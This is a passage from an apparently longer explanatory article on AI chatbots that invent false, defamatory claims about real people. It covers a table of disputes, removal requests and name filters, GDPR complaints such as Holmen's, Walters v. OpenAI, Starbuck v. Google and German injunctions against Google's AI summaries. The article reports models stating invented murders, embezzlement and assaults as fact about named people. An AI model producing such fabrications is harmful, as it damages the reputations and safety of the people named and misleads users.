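| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Private person | OpenAI | Data protection complaint pending |
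| A doctor in Germany | Senior hospital doctor and professor | Google | Injunction, September 2026 |
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | OpenAI | Dropped the claim without suing |
| Mark Walters | American radio host | OpenAI | Lost, May 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | American activist and filmmaker | Meta | Settled, August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | As above | Google | Court let the case proceed, July 2026 |
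| James Keene | Author whose story became a television series | Google | Court let part of the case proceed, September 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric | American solar company | Google | Pending in a state court |
| Two publishers in Munich | Companies | Google | Injunction, May 2026 |

Only Holmen was clearly a private person. The doctor is the most like Henrike Osslund, because he was prominent in his profession but apparently not outside it. This list is weak evidence of whom models invent facts about most often, since it leaves out everyone who never found out or couldn't afford a lawyer. Hood gave up mainly because of the cost, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey of five of these disputes by a Taiwanese outlet that also sells reputation services.

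### Asking the company

The easiest step is to contact the developer. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but they must explain what is wrong and have proof of identity ready. OpenAI decides case by case and may refuse, and a successful request doesn't affect other websites or search engines. Google has a feedback button under its AI summaries and a separate form for reporting illegal content. 報新聞 describes these options but doesn't report how many requests either company receives or grants. Without those figures, people outside the companies can't tell how well the options work.

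The court cases show how Google handled a few complaints. When lawyers for the two Munich publishers emailed Google on 2 February 2026, it replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, but according to the judgment of the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), a search eight days later still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The summary eventually changed to a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The German doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the claims, and Google replied that it would take no action.

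A developer can also block a name altogether with a name filter, which is software outside the model that stops any answer containing that name. ChatGPT had described Hood as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. OpenAI corrected the description in a newer version, while an older version returned an error message when users asked about him, as such a filter would.

A name filter doesn't require changing the model, but it can't distinguish between people with the same name. If a developer blocked "Henrike Osslund" to stop a model from attributing the accountant's conviction to the historian, the filter would also block every accurate answer about the historian's articles and every legitimate answer about the accountant. It could still miss "H. Osslund" or a description that identifies the historian by her university and field.

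A filter on Paul Dremmick's name would block almost no accurate information, because the model has none about him. If he were called John Smith, the filter would also block answers about thousands of other people.

### The right to accurate data in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It also gives people, famous or not, the right to have false data about them corrected, and they can complain to a public authority without hiring a lawyer.

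Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. No such crime had taken place, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the murders supposedly happened. The age gap between two of his sons was also close to the one in the answer. He wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

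The privacy organisation noyb took up Holmen's case. Its *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also requests a temporary limit on processing his data and suggests a fine. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but Holmen would not receive the money.

OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model can't meet the accuracy rule, and argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. No authority has yet ruled on that argument in Holmen's case.

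noyb had argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI's office in Dublin seemed to have no real say over the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority anyway. In late November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, and its last recorded event was an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's inaccuracy, in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, also went to Ireland, from Austria, and was still open after 19 months.

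The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that people contacted the Irish data protection authority 45% more often in 2025 than in 2024. It attributes the rise largely to people using language models to draft their complaints.

### Why a model is hard to correct

A clerk can find a false address in a company's database and change it, but a language model has no entry for Holmen to change. Fine-tuning the model on a correction can disturb what it has learned about similar names, although one correction would presumably do much less damage than the thousands of facts that Kaplan and colleagues used.

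An invented claim is also hard to remove because the model may never have stored it. ChatGPT might still invent a different crime after being trained not to call Holmen a murderer. A lasting correction has to teach the model the truth or to decline to answer, and the developer would have to repeat or preserve that correction in every later model.

Web search makes some of these errors less likely. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT may no longer repeat the story now that it can search. But Holmen was a private man before his complaint made him well documented, and many of the pages that a search for him now finds are probably about the false murder story.

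### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters sued over a ChatGPT answer that only one journalist, Frederick Riehl, is known to have seen. Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to a complaint in a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After more queries, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this. According to ABA Journal, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it.

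Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for the ruling. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that ChatGPT had displayed warnings, Riehl knew from experience that it could make things up, and the complaint was newer than the model's training data. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had not shown any damage for which he could recover money.

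The first reason depends heavily on who the reader was. A customer who asked about Dremmick, believed he had a conviction for theft and hired someone else would be a far better witness than Riehl. The second reason is more worrying for private people, because Cason did not find even ordinary negligence, which means failing to act as a reasonable publisher would. If developers can avoid negligence by working as hard as their competitors to reduce errors, a claimant could lose even though every competitor's model fabricates facts. However, this is one trial court's decision, and other courts don't have to follow it.

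### Public and private figures in US law

Public figures must prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private people usually have to prove only that the publisher was more likely than not negligent.

Actual malice is hard to apply to a chatbot because the claimant has to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication, and no employee writes the answer or reads it before the user does. Robby Starbuck, whom both sides treat as a public figure for now, relies partly on the warnings he gave Google. He posted about false claims in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI made after those letters, including that he had sexually assaulted several women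 and had shot a man in the leg.

On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but did not decide whether Google is liable (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Delaware courts accept the claimant's factual allegations as true and ask only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google does not contend that the statements are true, and it accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams distinguished the case from *Walters* because that judgment came after evidence had been gathered, including evidence about which warnings the reader had seen.

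A US law known as Section 230 usually protects websites from liability for what others post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that the law does not protect a company from liability for text its own AI generates.

### Publication and damage

Private people have a lighter burden of proving fault, but that may not help much if nobody can show that the statement reached anyone else. Defamation requires publication to a third party, so a search that the claimant makes alone doesn't count. Courts can presume that somebody read a printed newspaper article, but a chatbot gives each user a separate answer, and outsiders normally can't see the records. Holmen's complaint names no one else who received the murder story, so a defamation claim by him might fail in an American court.

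Even Starbuck may struggle here. Two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them, but his lawyer acknowledged that identifying them could become a problem. He also alleges that false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's AI. Adams let him rely on it for now because it could be true, but chatbots don't normally have access to such records, so the number may well be another fabrication.

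Damage is also easier to show for someone with an audience or a business. Wolf River Electric claims that Google's defamation cost it $24.7 million in 2024. Starbuck points to death threats and his fear of an attack. The proof required varies by state. Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for some kinds of accusation, while Tennessee doesn't presume damage but accepts evidence of humiliation, emotional distress or lost standing in the community. Osslund could describe her distress, but if a university read a false claim and dropped her application without saying why, she would have no evidence of the larger loss.

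### German courts and the platform's own words

German courts have given claimants quicker relief, mostly by ordering companies to stop publishing the false claims. In May 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google's AI summaries are Google's own content, in a case where a summary about two publishers had mixed in information about other companies and linked the publishers to subscription scams. Courts hold an ordinary search engine liable only after someone notifies it of a clear violation, because the internet would be unusable without search. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich judges saw no such need for AI summaries, since the search links already help users find their way. The judges also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves. Google faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

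The court in Aachen applied this reasoning to the doctor. His sworn statement was enough to make it credible that the claim was false. He didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, and an order to stop doesn't require proof of financial loss; both are main obstacles in American law. The judges also gave weight to his two warnings, and Starbuck hopes the Delaware court will do the same in his case. A complaint to the company can therefore help even if the company rejects it.

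The Aachen judges also wrote that Google could have discovered the mistake by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI. That check is unreliable, because a model can repeat an error or accept an unfounded objection. The Munich court suggested a more reliable one, comparing the answer with the pages it was based on. This works for search summaries but not for answers a model generates without retrieving any pages.

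Four days after the Munich ruling, however, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the ruling may not apply to false claims about a person. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the wider question of liability in an appeal from Hamm, where another court held a company responsible for AI output under competition law.

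The order the doctor obtained covers three versions of the text in one Google product. He may have to start again if another company's chatbot makes the same mistake. He learned of the claims only because a colleague had searched for his name. OpenAI and Google don't notify people when their models invent something about them, so Dremmick could lose customers over an invented conviction without ever learning about it.
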